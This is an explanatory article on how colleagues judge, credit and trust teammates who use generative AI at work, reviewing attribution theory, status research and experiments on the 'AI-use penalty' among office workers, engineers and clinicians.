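# Status, credit and trust between AI-assisted and unassisted members of the same team

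## What changes when only some members of a team rely on AI?

In some office teams, some people now use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images in response to instructions, for much of their drafting and analysis, while others in the same job rarely or never use it. An *AI-assisted member* is a team member who relies on AI for a substantial part of the work they hand to others. An *unassisted member* does comparable work with little or no AI. Researchers in psychology, management and computer science study how these colleagues judge one another, how they assign credit and blame, and whether those judgments help or hinder the team in catching its mistakes.

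For example, a market research team might have to estimate demand for a product in a new country. Ruth covers retail and spends four days reading the sources, running the numbers and writing the report herself. Martin covers wholesale and has an AI model collect sources, run a first analysis and draft most of the text. He then spends a day checking the draft and replaces two figures he cannot trace. The two reports are equally good. A teammate must now build a sales forecast on both, and a manager must sign them off before the client sees them.

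*Status* is a person's standing in a group, and it affects whose judgment counts. If the two reports rest on different assumptions about prices, readers will probably side with the analyst who has more status. *Credit* is recognition, pay or advancement for a piece of work, here perhaps the lead on the next project. For the teammate, *trust* means building on Martin's figures without redoing them. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) draws on an older account from organizational research in which trust depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. The teammate could doubt Martin on any of the three. She might suspect that he could not have written the report alone, that he has left the checking to her, or that he is passing off a machine's work as his own. If he had skipped his day of checking, she might have received *workslop*,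 AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to correct or complete.

The manager's signature is meant to provide *human oversight*, in which people with the necessary knowledge and authority check AI output, correct it and, where needed, reject it. A manager who does not know which parts of a report came from a model is poorly placed to do this.

Only Martin knows which paragraphs the model drafted and which figures he traced. The teammate and the manager see only the finished text and the date it arrived. Choudhuri and colleagues point out that most research on AI-supported work has looked at the person using the tool, although the recipient is often someone else who cannot see what the tool did. If Martin doesn't mention the AI, his readers may well assume that he wrote every word. According to the University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use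 in everyday messages*, the psychologists Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar found that recipients who didn't know how an everyday message was written assumed a person had written it and thought well of the sender.

Martin could tell his teammates that he used AI. *Disclosure* means telling colleagues about one's AI use, and possibly about its purpose and the checks on it. *Exposure* means that others discover AI use the person did not disclose. Either way, his teammates may not see the day he spent checking. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (Wu and Jiao, 2026) starts from the premise that coworkers can observe that a colleague uses AI and can read the result, but see little of the prompting, sifting, verifying and correcting in between. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) predicted that AI would cut the mental effort of simple tasks by 35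 percent, but the real saving was smaller. A teammate who makes the same error about Martin will underestimate how much work he did. Ruth has a different problem, since nothing in her report proves that she wrote it without AI.

### How common such teams are

In 2026, it is common for some colleagues to use AI at work and others not to. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 percent of US workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their job in May 2026. The figure was 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024, according to the same survey's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026).

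Bick and colleagues describe this adoption as "widespread but shallow". Of the workers who prepare research reports, the task in the example, 60.7 percent use AI to do it. That is one of the highest rates in the survey, and no task exceeds 70 percent. So even for the tasks where AI use is most common, a sizable minority of workers do not use it.

The 45 percent includes anyone who said they use AI at work, however little. Frequency of use is a better way to identify AI-assisted members in the sense above. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 16 percent of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, and 32 percent used it at least a few times a week. Daily use reached 44 percent in technology and 29 percent in finance. Both surveys sample individuals, so they show how much workers differ but not how often AI-assisted and unassisted members share a team.

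### How observers explain a good result

Attribution theory is the part of social psychology that deals with how people explain what others do. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed a *discounting principle*, which Rosenfield and Stephan (1977) restate in *When discounting fails*. It holds that observers give a cause less weight in explaining an outcome to the degree that other causes are present. If Ruth writes a good report alone and Martin writes one with AI, observers following this principle would give Martin's ability and effort less weight than Ruth's, because the AI could also explain the quality of his report.

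It is reasonable to give people somewhat less credit for good work done with AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of all analysts are strong, and that without AI a strong analyst produces a good report 80 percent of the time and a weak one 20 percent. A reader who sees one good unaided report should then put the chance that its author is strong at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent. Now suppose that AI raises the two rates to 90 and 70 percent. An equally good report written with AI is weaker evidence of its author's ability, because the chance that the author is strong is now only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent.

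As long as strong analysts still do better with AI than weak ones, a good report cannot lower the reader's estimate of Martin below the initial 50 percent. Discounting therefore cannot explain why a reader would think him *worse* than the average analyst. That reader must have another reason, most likely a view of why he used AI.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), 139 participants explained what had led a man called John to use AI for parts of a message. The researchers sorted the answers under 145 tags, 84 of which concerned John's competence (he needed help finding the words, or he was lazy). Other answers pointed to his circumstances, such as a shortage of time or a sensitive topic. Wu and Jiao add that coworkers may suspect a colleague of using AI to blur who is responsible if the work turns out badly, a suspicion that matters more in a workplace.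 But where a team has accepted AI and responsibilities are clear, they say, coworkers may instead see its use as a reasonable way to do the job.

Discounting and suspicion can both produce an *AI-use penalty*, a lower rating of a person's ability, effort or trustworthiness because they used AI, even when their work is just as good. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reported a penalty of this kind.

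The discounting should be weaker among teammates who have known each other a long time. Rosenfield and Stephan showed students a videotape in which a man named Bob turned hostile in a group discussion. The students had already read about Bob's temperament and the group's attitude to open hostility. Kelley's principle predicts that strong information about one cause will reduce the weight observers give the other, but this did not happen. After a second experiment, in which students learned about only one of the causes, the researchers concluded that observers may discount a cause only when they have no prior information about it.

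The invented numbers are consistent with this. A teammate who is already 95 percent sure that Martin is a strong analyst would become about 99 percent sure after a good unaided report and about 96 percent sure after a good one written with AI. That is a difference of three points, compared with 24 for a stranger. However, the students in the study were undergraduates judging a man on a screen, so applying the result to colleagues of ten years is an inference.

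*Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1977) proposes instead that people look for causes only until they have found enough to explain the outcome, and ignore the rest. Participants discounted less when they were more motivated and had to face their own discounting. If this explanation is right, a manager who thinks hard about what Martin contributed before deciding his bonus should discount his contribution less than a colleague who notices an AI label in passing.

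### Whose judgment counts

Attribution theory covers how people judge a person's work. A team must also decide whom to listen to, often before anyone has finished any work. Status characteristics theory, which grew out of research by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, explains how groups make that decision. Group members seldom know who is best at a task, so they go by visible markers. Some markers relate to a particular skill, as a qualification in statistics does. Others, such as rank or gender, carry a general expectation of competence, and groups tend to apply them even to unrelated tasks unless something shows that the marker is irrelevant. Members with the favorable marker have more influence, and others show them more *deference*, which means accepting another person's judgment in place of one's own.

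Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. They randomly varied whether the author's title was "Level 1" or the much more senior "Principal". Engineers rated identical code as less readable and less secure, and its author as less skillful, when the author had the junior title. The differences were modest, and the title did not affect whether reviewers would recommend the author for a job. The researchers also varied a label about AI use, which did not change the ratings in this group.

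The theory does not specify whether AI use should count for or against a team member. Martin's teammates could take it as a sign that he cannot manage alone and give his views less weight, or as a sign that he has mastered a valuable tool and defer to him even on questions where the tool is no help. Much depends on what the team already values and on the rank Martin held before they learned he used AI.

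### What different kinds of study can show

Much of the evidence comes from *vignette experiments*, in which participants judge a described person or piece of work, with one detail varied at random. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, the code stayed the same and only the engineer's job title varied, so any difference in ratings must come from the title. Workplace records are harder to interpret. Across more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had roughly 62 percent lower odds of heavy pushback than junior ones, but nobody can tell from these records alone how much of the gap comes from better code and how much from more lenient reviewers. From a rough comparison of the two studies, Butler and colleagues estimate that bias could account for about a third of the gap at Google.

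*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used vignettes because controlled field experiments in workplaces can be infeasible or too expensive. In the study, 248 knowledge workers read scenarios about doing tasks with or without AI and reported weaker intentions to ask colleagues for help when AI was involved. The colleagues were hypothetical, so the study measured intentions rather than actual requests for help.

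The larger weakness is that most experiments on the AI-use penalty ask people to judge strangers described on paper, not longtime teammates. Discounting should be strongest for strangers, and markers such as job titles matter most when people know little else about each other. Both points suggest that these experiments overstate the penalty in established teams. But real interaction could also increase the penalty, because suspicion about a teammate can harden over months and spread among colleagues.

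A *field experiment* comes closer to working life because researchers randomly choose which people in real jobs experience a change, then record what follows. A company might require a random half of its teams to label AI-assisted reports, then measure how long reviewers spend on each report and count the errors they catch. Field experiments provide the best evidence on behavior, but they need a willing employer, and the results may hold only for that employer's staff and rules.

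Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several surveys and reports that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of workers were using generative AI for their jobs that November. TechInformed, a technology news site, attributes such gaps partly to differences in question wording and in what respondents know, and possibly to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good. That bias is a particular problem here because people who hide their AI use from colleagues may also hide it in a survey.

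It is also hard to establish cause and effect from surveys. When Wu and Jiao surveyed 375 coworkers, those who saw more AI use in a colleague gave that colleague less help. But people who already think little of a colleague may be quicker to notice that colleague's AI use. Wu and Jiao therefore added a scenario experiment in which they varied the AI use.

*Interview studies* are better at showing how people reason, and they can reveal things researchers had not thought to ask about. Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 people at Microsoft about specific episodes with good and bad co-workers, and drew a list of 75 qualities from the interviews. Because so few interviews cannot show how widely a view is shared, the researchers then put the list to 1,534 employees. Even this larger group worked for one technology company where AI was already routine.

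### From judgment to error

Colleagues' opinions of AI use affect more than the feelings and career of the person who used it. Martin will act on what he believes his teammate and manager think of AI, whether or not he is right. He may disclose his use, keep quiet about it, cut it back, or confine it to work that nobody watches. His choice determines what the other two know when they receive the report, and therefore which figures they think to check.

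Suppose he notices a week later that his day of checking missed an error in a figure his teammate used for a forecast. If he reports the error, he may have to explain how it got there. Whether he reports it will depend partly on the team's *psychological safety*, a shared belief that members can admit mistakes and raise doubts without punishment. If he expects his use of AI to count against him, he has one more reason to say nothing and leave the forecast wrong.

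## Do colleagues think less of a teammate who uses AI?

People usually think less of a colleague who uses AI, at least on first impressions. Chow and colleagues call this "fairly established". Their evidence includes the software company Atlassian's *new research shows honesty about ai use at work is backfiring*, an experiment in which 961 US knowledge workers judged the same email. Why people react this way, and whether they are right to, is less settled.

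### Four experiments with strangers

Reif and colleagues ran four experiments with 4,439 participants in total. They preregistered all four, setting down their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

In the first experiment, researchers asked 497 people to imagine using either a generative AI tool or a tool for building dashboards (screens that display business data) for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They were also less willing to tell colleagues which tool they had used. Dashboard tools save labor too, so these worries cannot be about labor-saving software in general.

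The second experiment tested whether such fears are justified. According to Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025), 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker, or no help. They rated the employees who had help from AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than those in either of the other groups.

In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then played hiring managers and considered candidates who used AI either daily or never. The managers knew that their own pay would depend on how well the candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who never used it, while managers who used it frequently tended to prefer the daily users.

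The fourth experiment tested what might reduce the penalty. Its 1,006 participants judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalized emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used conventional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who did not use AI themselves were more likely to think the candidates who did were lazy. Those who thought these candidates lazy rated them a worse fit for the job, especially when the task was manual. For the digital task, the penalty disappeared, and participants considered the AI users slightly better suited than the other candidates.

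*Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll on the first three experiments, gives the differences in ratings in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual ratings vary. Its chart ends at one standard deviation in either direction, so the gaps can be no larger than that. A single figure would not be informative for the hiring experiment, because the effect changes direction depending on the manager's own AI use.

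Reif told Dolan that the evaluators were judging strangers, so she could not say what would happen to an employee with a long reputation for hard work who starts using AI.

### Clinicians judging a fellow doctor

The penalty is larger in a study of one profession. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, recruited 276 clinicians, most of them physicians, from the Johns Hopkins health system in August and September 2024. Each clinician read one of three versions of a case in which a doctor assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug to lower blood sugar. The doctor uses no AI in the first version, uses generative AI as the main decision-making tool in the second, and uses it only as "an additional level of verification" in the third. The recommendation is the same in all three.

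| Average rating | No AI | AI as a check | AI as the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The gap in rated clinical skill between the doctor without AI and the doctor who relied on it is 2.14 points, or about 1.5 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a change of a few words. The gap shrinks to 0.94 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, when the doctor uses AI only as a check.

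The same clinicians thought that AI could help make the doctor's assessment more accurate. Yang and colleagues contrast this with the low ratings, but the clinicians agreed only weakly, averaging 4.30 on a scale whose midpoint is 4. They rated a version of AI customized for Johns Hopkins higher, at 4.96. Believing that a tool improves decisions is also compatible with believing that the doctors who turn to it are weaker.

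The effect may not be the same size in other workplaces. Roughly 7 percent of the about 4,000 clinicians invited through a mailing list completed the survey, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to take part. The case was also routine, and a doctor who needs AI to choose a common diabetes drug probably looks weaker than one who consults it about a rare disease.

### Less effort, less ability or less independence?

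Observers could think less of an AI user because they assume the person made little effort, lacks ability, or cannot work without help. Reif and colleagues write in their poster that AI creates "attributional ambiguity" because it reduces the need for both effort and ability. Someone who sees only a teammate's finished report cannot tell whether AI replaced effort or ability.

Asking people to rate several traits makes it difficult to separate these explanations, because the ratings tend to move together. In the first Duke experiment, the correlations between participants' answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 in strength, where 1 is a perfect correlation, according to a figure reproduced in Low (2025), *Why New Research Reports AI Use Viewed As "Lazy, Incompetent" By Co-Workers*. People who expected others to think them lazy mostly expected to look incompetent too. Participants may have been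 reporting one general impression on every scale.

Asking people for their reasons in their own words does not fully solve the problem. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* puts laziness and needing help to find the words in one large group of answers about John's competence, so readers cannot tell which mattered more. Of the 145 tags, 52 (more than a third) referred to John's situation and only 9 to bad character or a lack of warmth. People who explained John's behavior freely were more generous than observers in the Duke experiments, who often attributed AI use to "personal deficits" rather than circumstances, as Shein (2025) reports in *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*.

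The best evidence for the effort explanation is the fourth Duke experiment, in which participants who thought a candidate was lazy also thought the candidate was a worse fit. But the researchers measured perceived laziness without varying it, so a general dislike of AI users could have led participants to make both judgments. Reif suggested to Dolan that the penalty may depend on what evaluators imagine AI users do with the time they save. If so, Martin's teammates might think he is productive if they assume he spent his spare days on another project, but lazy if they assume he did nothing.

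People can also see a lack of effort as a moral failing. *A Costly Co-Pilot?*, which covers four studies with 1,219 participants in three countries, found much lower ratings of moral character for people who did a task with AI than for people who did it without. In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people who used AI for personal messages seemed lazier, less caring and less trustworthy, even when they finished the message themselves, had good reasons and were honest about it. Using AI for practical tasks such as writing code or organizing schedules drew far less criticism. Effort in a personal message is a sign that the sender cares, which most people don't look for in a schedule. Martin would probably risk more by having AI write a farewell note to a colleague than by having it draft his market report.

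The clinician study is a better test of the effort explanation, although it was not designed as one. A doctor who makes a decision and then checks it with AI has done more work than a doctor who makes the same decision and stops. Low effort alone would not explain why clinicians rated the doctor who checked 0.94 points lower on skill. They may have seen the check as a sign of self-doubt, or they may dislike any use of AI in medicine.

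Yang and colleagues did not include a doctor who asks a human colleague for a second opinion, so their study cannot show whether doctors are rated lower for using AI or for needing any help. They cite earlier research in which people who seek advice appear less competent even when the advice improves their decision. In the second Duke experiment, AI users got lower ratings than people who had human help, though both kinds of help make a person less independent, so needing help cannot be the full explanation. One possible reason is that a colleague usually helps with part of a task, while an observer can easily imagine AI doing all of it. The Duke researchers did not vary how much of the work the AI did, but the clinician study suggests that this matters a great deal, because the drop in skill ratings shrank by more than half when the doctor used AI only as a check.

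According to Wu and Jiao, help from coworkers drops because a colleague who works with AI comes to look dependent on it. Martin could answer doubts about his effort by describing his day of checking, but he could answer doubts about his independence only by doing some of the work without AI where others can see it.

### Is the penalty a reasonable inference?

The penalty may not be a bias, because AI use may be real evidence about a person. The invented numbers in the previous section justified some discount, but not a rating below the average analyst. However, strong and weak analysts were assumed to be equally likely to use AI.

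*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the assumption. In its economic model, people produce work to show how capable they are. AI saves less able people more effort, so they start using it for easier work than more able people do. In some of the model's outcomes, the less able buy AI assistance while the more able produce work of the same quality by hand. If observers could see who had used AI, they would have another clue to ability.

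Suppose, in the earlier example, that 30 percent of strong analysts and 70 percent of weak ones use AI for reports like Martin's, and that AI again gives them good reports 90 and 70 percent of the time, respectively. A reader who knows this and sees one good AI-assisted report should put the chance that its author is strong at about 36 percent, down from the initial 50. If 70 percent of strong analysts and 30 percent of weak ones use AI instead, the chance rises to 75 percent. The same report can therefore count for or against its author, depending on who in that workplace tends to use AI, which a reader cannot work out from the report itself.

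Even a correct estimate of someone's unaided skill may have little to do with the decision at hand. Suppose again that strong and weak analysts are equally likely to use AI, so that after one good report each, the chance of being a strong analyst is 80 percent for Ruth and 56 percent for Martin. Their manager now has to choose one of them for the next project, and the chances of a good report follow from the same invented numbers:

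| Conditions on the next project | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can use AI | 68% | 54% |
| Both use AI | 86% | 81% |
| Each works as before | 68% | 81% |

If the client forbids AI, the manager has good reason to prefer Ruth. If both analysts will use it, there is almost no difference between them. If each keeps working as before, Martin is the better choice, although Ruth is more likely to be the stronger analyst. A manager who rejects Martin in that case because he "needs" AI is making a bad decision, even though the conclusion about his skill is sensible.

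Unaided skill matters most when the tool is unavailable, when a junior employee is supposed to be learning the job, or when someone has to notice that the AI is wrong. A lot of ordinary work involves catching such errors. Martin found two figures he could not trace, and a weaker analyst might have let them through. So his teammate has good reason to care whether he could judge such a report without AI, even if he will never have to write one without it. The clinicians could say the same of a doctor who relies on AI for a prescription.

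When unaided skill does matter, testing it is better than guessing it from someone's choice of tools. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that generative AI makes impressive evidence of skill easier to produce, and that evaluating people without AI may restore the value of such evidence. The manager could spend ten minutes in a meeting asking Martin to explain his assumptions about prices, and would learn more about his skill than from knowing that he used AI.

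Some of the judgments in the experiments are hard to defend as sound inference. In the clinician study, the score for clinical skill was the average of two ratings, one of the doctor's skill in managing the case and one of how appropriate the recommendation was. The two ratings were closely correlated, and their average fell by more than two points, so the clinicians almost certainly thought less of the recommendation as well as of the doctor, even though the recommendation and the patient were the same. Someone who cannot judge a treatment may reasonably consider its source, but practicing clinicians should be able to judge a routine diabetes prescription on its merits.

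The hiring experiment also suggests that some of these judgments are wrong. All the managers stood to earn more by choosing well, and they had the same kind of information about the candidates. Managers who never used AI treated a candidate's daily use as a bad sign, while managers who used it often treated it as a good one. Daily AI use cannot predict both worse and better performance on the same task, so at least one group was misreading it. Frequent users may know more about what AI use indicates, or they may favor people who resemble them.

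The manual task in the fourth experiment raises a similar doubt. Microsoft Office is no more useful than AI for writing notes by hand, but participants who did not use AI rated the AI users lower than the Office users. They seem to have taken AI use at the computer as a sign of general laziness. Lazier people may be more drawn to AI, but some people surely use it to get more done. Reif told Dolan it was ironic that employees may use AI because they are motivated and then appear unmotivated for using it.

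*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) comes closest to testing the inference directly. In its experiment, workers scored 20 real profiles of other workers, each showing how accurate the person had been in a first job and how much they had relied on AI. The evaluators earned more if their scores matched the number of correct answers those people gave in a second job. Among equally accurate people, they gave lower scores to those who had relied more on AI, even though they had experienced an employer judging their own AI use.

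Evaluators were paid for correct predictions, which gave them a reason to set aside resentment or a wish to appear principled, so the lower scores probably reflect what they believed. But that belief was sound only if heavier AI users gave fewer correct answers in the second job than lighter users who had been equally accurate in the first.

The evidence supports rating a stranger who uses AI modestly lower on unaided ability when that ability matters for the job. It does not support rating identical work lower because AI was used, and the case for treating AI use as a sign of laziness is weak.

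### Who pays a larger penalty

Reif and colleagues used 384 descriptions in their second experiment, varying the employee's age, gender, occupation and source of help. Age, gender and occupation did not change the size of the penalty. Reif told Dolan that this surprised the team, and that she had thought evaluators might treat a 25-year-old differently from someone over 40.

Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) found much the same when they studied patients' views in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*. They showed 1,030 US adults advertisements for family doctors who either used AI or never used it. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less warm, and the size of this penalty did not reliably vary with the doctor's age, gender or race. AI use accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in competence ratings, compared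 with 27 percent in the clinician study. The studies had different designs, but these figures give no sign that patients judge AI use more harshly than fellow clinicians do.

Other research has found that the penalty varies between groups. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among engineers, it was larger for women and older workers. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on freelancers, cites studies in which novices suffer more than established professionals when others think they have used AI. The result for novices need not conflict with the Duke finding on age, because a 45-year-old can be new to a job. It also fits the earlier point that the penalty is smaller when people already know a person's record, since a newcomer hasn't built one yet.

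How harshly people are judged for using AI may depend more on who is judging than on who is being judged. In the Duke experiments, people who did not use AI were the harshest evaluators. Reis and colleagues found that participants under 45 penalized doctors for AI use more heavily than older participants did, though they had not planned this analysis and advise caution about the result. They suggest that younger people may know more about AI's limitations and so be warier of it in medicine.

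## Does the penalty fade once AI use is normal?

If people who don't use AI judge its users most harshly, the penalty should shrink as more people start using AI. Butler and colleagues think it may fade where AI use is normal, but Schilke and Reimann, whose thirteen experiments Butler and colleagues summarize, expect it to persist as AI spreads. Schilke and Reimann found that evaluators who liked technology penalized AI users less, but still penalized them.

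Three experiments in which people judged identical work produced results that at first seem contradictory. Engineers at a Chinese technology company rated AI users lower, while engineers at Microsoft did not. US office workers rated AI users much lower, although nearly all such workers now use AI themselves.

### Two groups of engineers

Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu studied a company where using AI was not yet normal, even though the company had installed an AI coding assistant on every work device and promoted it for a year. Only 41 percent of its 28,698 engineers tried the assistant during 2024, according to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025).

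The researchers asked 1,026 engineers to review the same Python code, and randomly varied the author's gender and whether the author had used AI. When reviewers believed the author had used AI, their average rating of the author's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. This drop of 0.31 standard deviations is the 9 percent that Acar and colleagues report. Ratings of the code itself hardly differed, averaging 7.02 in one condition and 6.90 in the other, whereas the Johns Hopkins clinicians seem to have marked down the recommendation as well as the person.

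Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted the assistant. They rated authors who used AI 0.90 points (0.46 standard deviations) lower, while adopters rated them only 0.02 standard deviations lower. For the two groups to average 0.31 standard deviations, about two-thirds of the reviewers must have been non-adopters.

Women who used AI lost 0.83 points, and men who used it lost 0.41. Male non-adopters judged most harshly, taking 1.79 points off women who used AI. The figures Çıtak gives show that men also face a penalty, though a smaller one, whereas Gai says in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that male engineers who use AI escape it.

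Acar and colleagues' finding that the penalty was also more severe for older workers comes from a survey of 919 engineers, separate from their experiment. The engineers rated how far they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding ability if they used AI. Those aged 32 and over averaged 1.96 on a seven-point scale and younger ones 1.77, so older engineers expected a slightly larger penalty. This does not show that reviewers would impose one, and the experiment, as Çıtak describes it, did not test for it because the researchers varied only the author's gender and use of AI.

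Butler and colleagues collected 1,788 code reviews at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Of the 447 engineers who took part, 97.8 percent used AI to generate code, and more than half did so often or always. Each engineer judged four authors. According to a sentence in the commit message, the note that accompanies a code change, two had used AI and two had not.

The AI label lowered the author's rated competence by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061. The interval, which is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, includes zero but excludes a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found, about 0.28 on this scale. The researchers had not preregistered the study, but none of their measures showed a detectable effect of AI use, so they did not get this result by choosing a convenient measure.

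A "Principal" title raised the same reviewers' ratings of an author's competence by 0.178, about five times the estimated effect of the AI label, and their ratings of the code by 0.148. Senior reviewers favored senior authors no more than junior reviewers did. An earlier study of university students found that an author's seniority did not affect judgments of code quality. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals are more susceptible because they work in a hierarchy every day.

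### Did the Microsoft engineers notice the label?

The effect of job titles shows that the experiment could detect a modest bias, but not that the engineers read the sentence about AI, which was less visible. The author's job title appeared in a header beside a name and photograph. Participants also had to answer a question about the author's level after each review, which would have drawn their attention to titles in later reviews. AI use was mentioned in one sentence of the commit message, and participants were not asked about it.

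Butler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether each participant had noticed the label. They looked for mentions of AI in the optional written feedback and found them in 28 of 238 comments on code with the AI label and 7 of 236 on code without it. Some reviewers clearly noticed the label, but the number who did is unknown.

Every reviewer who missed the sentence would pull the measured effect toward zero. If only half the reviewers noticed it, a true penalty of 0.26 among those reviewers would show up as 0.13 in the average, just at the edge of the confidence interval. By the same arithmetic, the data rule out a penalty of 0.28 only if more than about 46 percent of reviewers noticed the sentence. Probably more than that did, since it took up a good part of a short message. Still, the study is better at ruling out a large penalty at Microsoft than a small one.

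The label for authors who had not used AI, "No AI was used in generating the code," also complicates the result, because it is the more surprising of the two labels in a company where almost everyone uses AI. Under the discounting principle, an engineer who writes equally good code without help should look more able, but the Microsoft reviewers gave no detectable extra credit for it. They may have missed the statement or not believed it, or they may have admired the skill but wondered why the author was avoiding a standard tool.

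### A large penalty where most people use AI

Atlassian ran its experiment in March and April 2026, several months after the Microsoft one. Participants read an email summarizing a business proposal, along with a short note on how a colleague had completed the work. Some notes did not mention AI, while others disclosed its use in varying detail and gave different reasons for it.

Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project when the note disclosed AI use. Atlassian also reports that participants rated this colleague "10x lazier", but the drop in recommendations is more informative, since a ratio like that can be large simply because few people call anyone lazy without a reason.

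The reason the colleague gave made some difference. When the note said that AI had saved time, 43 percent of participants would recommend the colleague, compared with 51 percent when it said that AI had supported the team and the client. The gain was 8 points and the average loss was 24, so Martin could not avoid most of the penalty by giving a better reason.

Participants also described how their own teams regarded AI, from "prohibited" to "celebrated". The difference in perceived laziness almost disappeared among participants whose companies celebrated AI, with leaders using it openly and publicizing successes. They also rated the AI user as more efficient than a colleague who said nothing about AI.

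Atlassian sells workplace software with AI features, so it benefits if employers encourage AI use. Its main advice, that companies should change their culture, suits that interest. The finding of a large penalty is less obviously convenient for Atlassian, and it agrees in direction with most of the academic experiments. The finding about culture deserves more caution, also because Atlassian did not assign people to workplaces at random. People who like AI may choose teams that celebrate it, or be quicker to describe an ordinary team that way, and they would probably judge an AI user kindly in any team.

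### Own use, local norms or visibility

| | Gai and colleagues | Butler and colleagues | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Engineers at a Chinese technology company | Engineers at Microsoft | US knowledge workers |
| AI use around them | 41% had tried the company's tool | 97.8% used AI to generate code | 94% used AI, in a separate survey |
| Work | Code | Code | Email |
| Comparison | An author who worked without AI | An author who stated that no AI was used | A colleague who did not mention AI |
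| Result for the AI user | Competence 0.31 standard deviations lower | No detectable difference | 24 points less likely to get a recommendation |

Time cannot explain the pattern, because the most recent of the three experiments found a strong penalty. The overall level of AI use cannot explain it either, because it was almost as high among the workers Atlassian surveyed as at Microsoft.

Whether evaluators use AI themselves explains the difference between the two groups of engineers well. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers who use AI impose a penalty of 0.02 standard deviations, while those who do not impose one of 0.46. If the same penalties applied in a group where 97.8 percent use AI, the average would be about 0.03. The estimate at Microsoft was 0.034, although the interval around it is wide enough to fit other predictions too. The hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues also fits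 this explanation, since the managers who avoided candidates who used AI were those who did not use it themselves.

But this explanation fails for the office workers. If the evaluators in Atlassian's experiment resembled the people in its survey, only about 6 percent of them did not use AI. Even if disclosure had led every non-user to withhold a recommendation they would otherwise have given, the average would have fallen by only 6 points, not 24. About a third of workers do not use AI regularly. If only they penalized AI use, nearly three-quarters of them would have had to change their recommendation. It is much more likely that many regular users also marked the colleague down.

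The workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* had just used AI themselves, yet in their rankings a person who was 10 percentage points less accurate than another could still place higher by relying less on AI.

It is also unclear whether using AI changes people's opinions. Engineers at the Chinese company could choose whether to use the assistant, and those who chose it may already have thought well of AI users. If so, persuading reluctant colleagues to use AI would not make them judge AI users less harshly. The Microsoft result is some evidence against this explanation, because a group in which nearly everyone uses AI probably includes some people who were reluctant at first.

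An explanation based on local norms fits all three results better. A norm here means that colleagues use AI often and agree that it is a proper way to do the job. The Microsoft engineers rated their comfort with others knowing that they generated code with AI at an average of 6.17 out of 7. At the Chinese company, management endorsed the assistant but most engineers had never tried it. Gai told HR Reporter that a team dedicated to promoting the tool had not closed the gaps in adoption, and recommends that executives use AI in front of their staff. Office workers may be in between, since they can regard their own AI use as sensible while suspecting that a colleague uses it to avoid work.

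How people learn about AI use may explain some of the remaining difference. Atlassian's participants knew little about the colleague beyond the email and the note, so the disclosure was hard to miss. The colleague also chose to mention AI, sometimes adding that it saved time, which draws attention to effort. A colleague who said nothing may have used AI too, as most workers do. Part of the 24-point gap may therefore be a reaction to the announcement. A routine label could provoke a weaker reaction, and Butler and colleagues note that Claude Code and other coding agents now add a standard line crediting AI as a co-author.

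The kind of work may also matter. Participants in University of Kent research criticized AI use for code less than for personal messages, and a business email arguably falls somewhere between the two.

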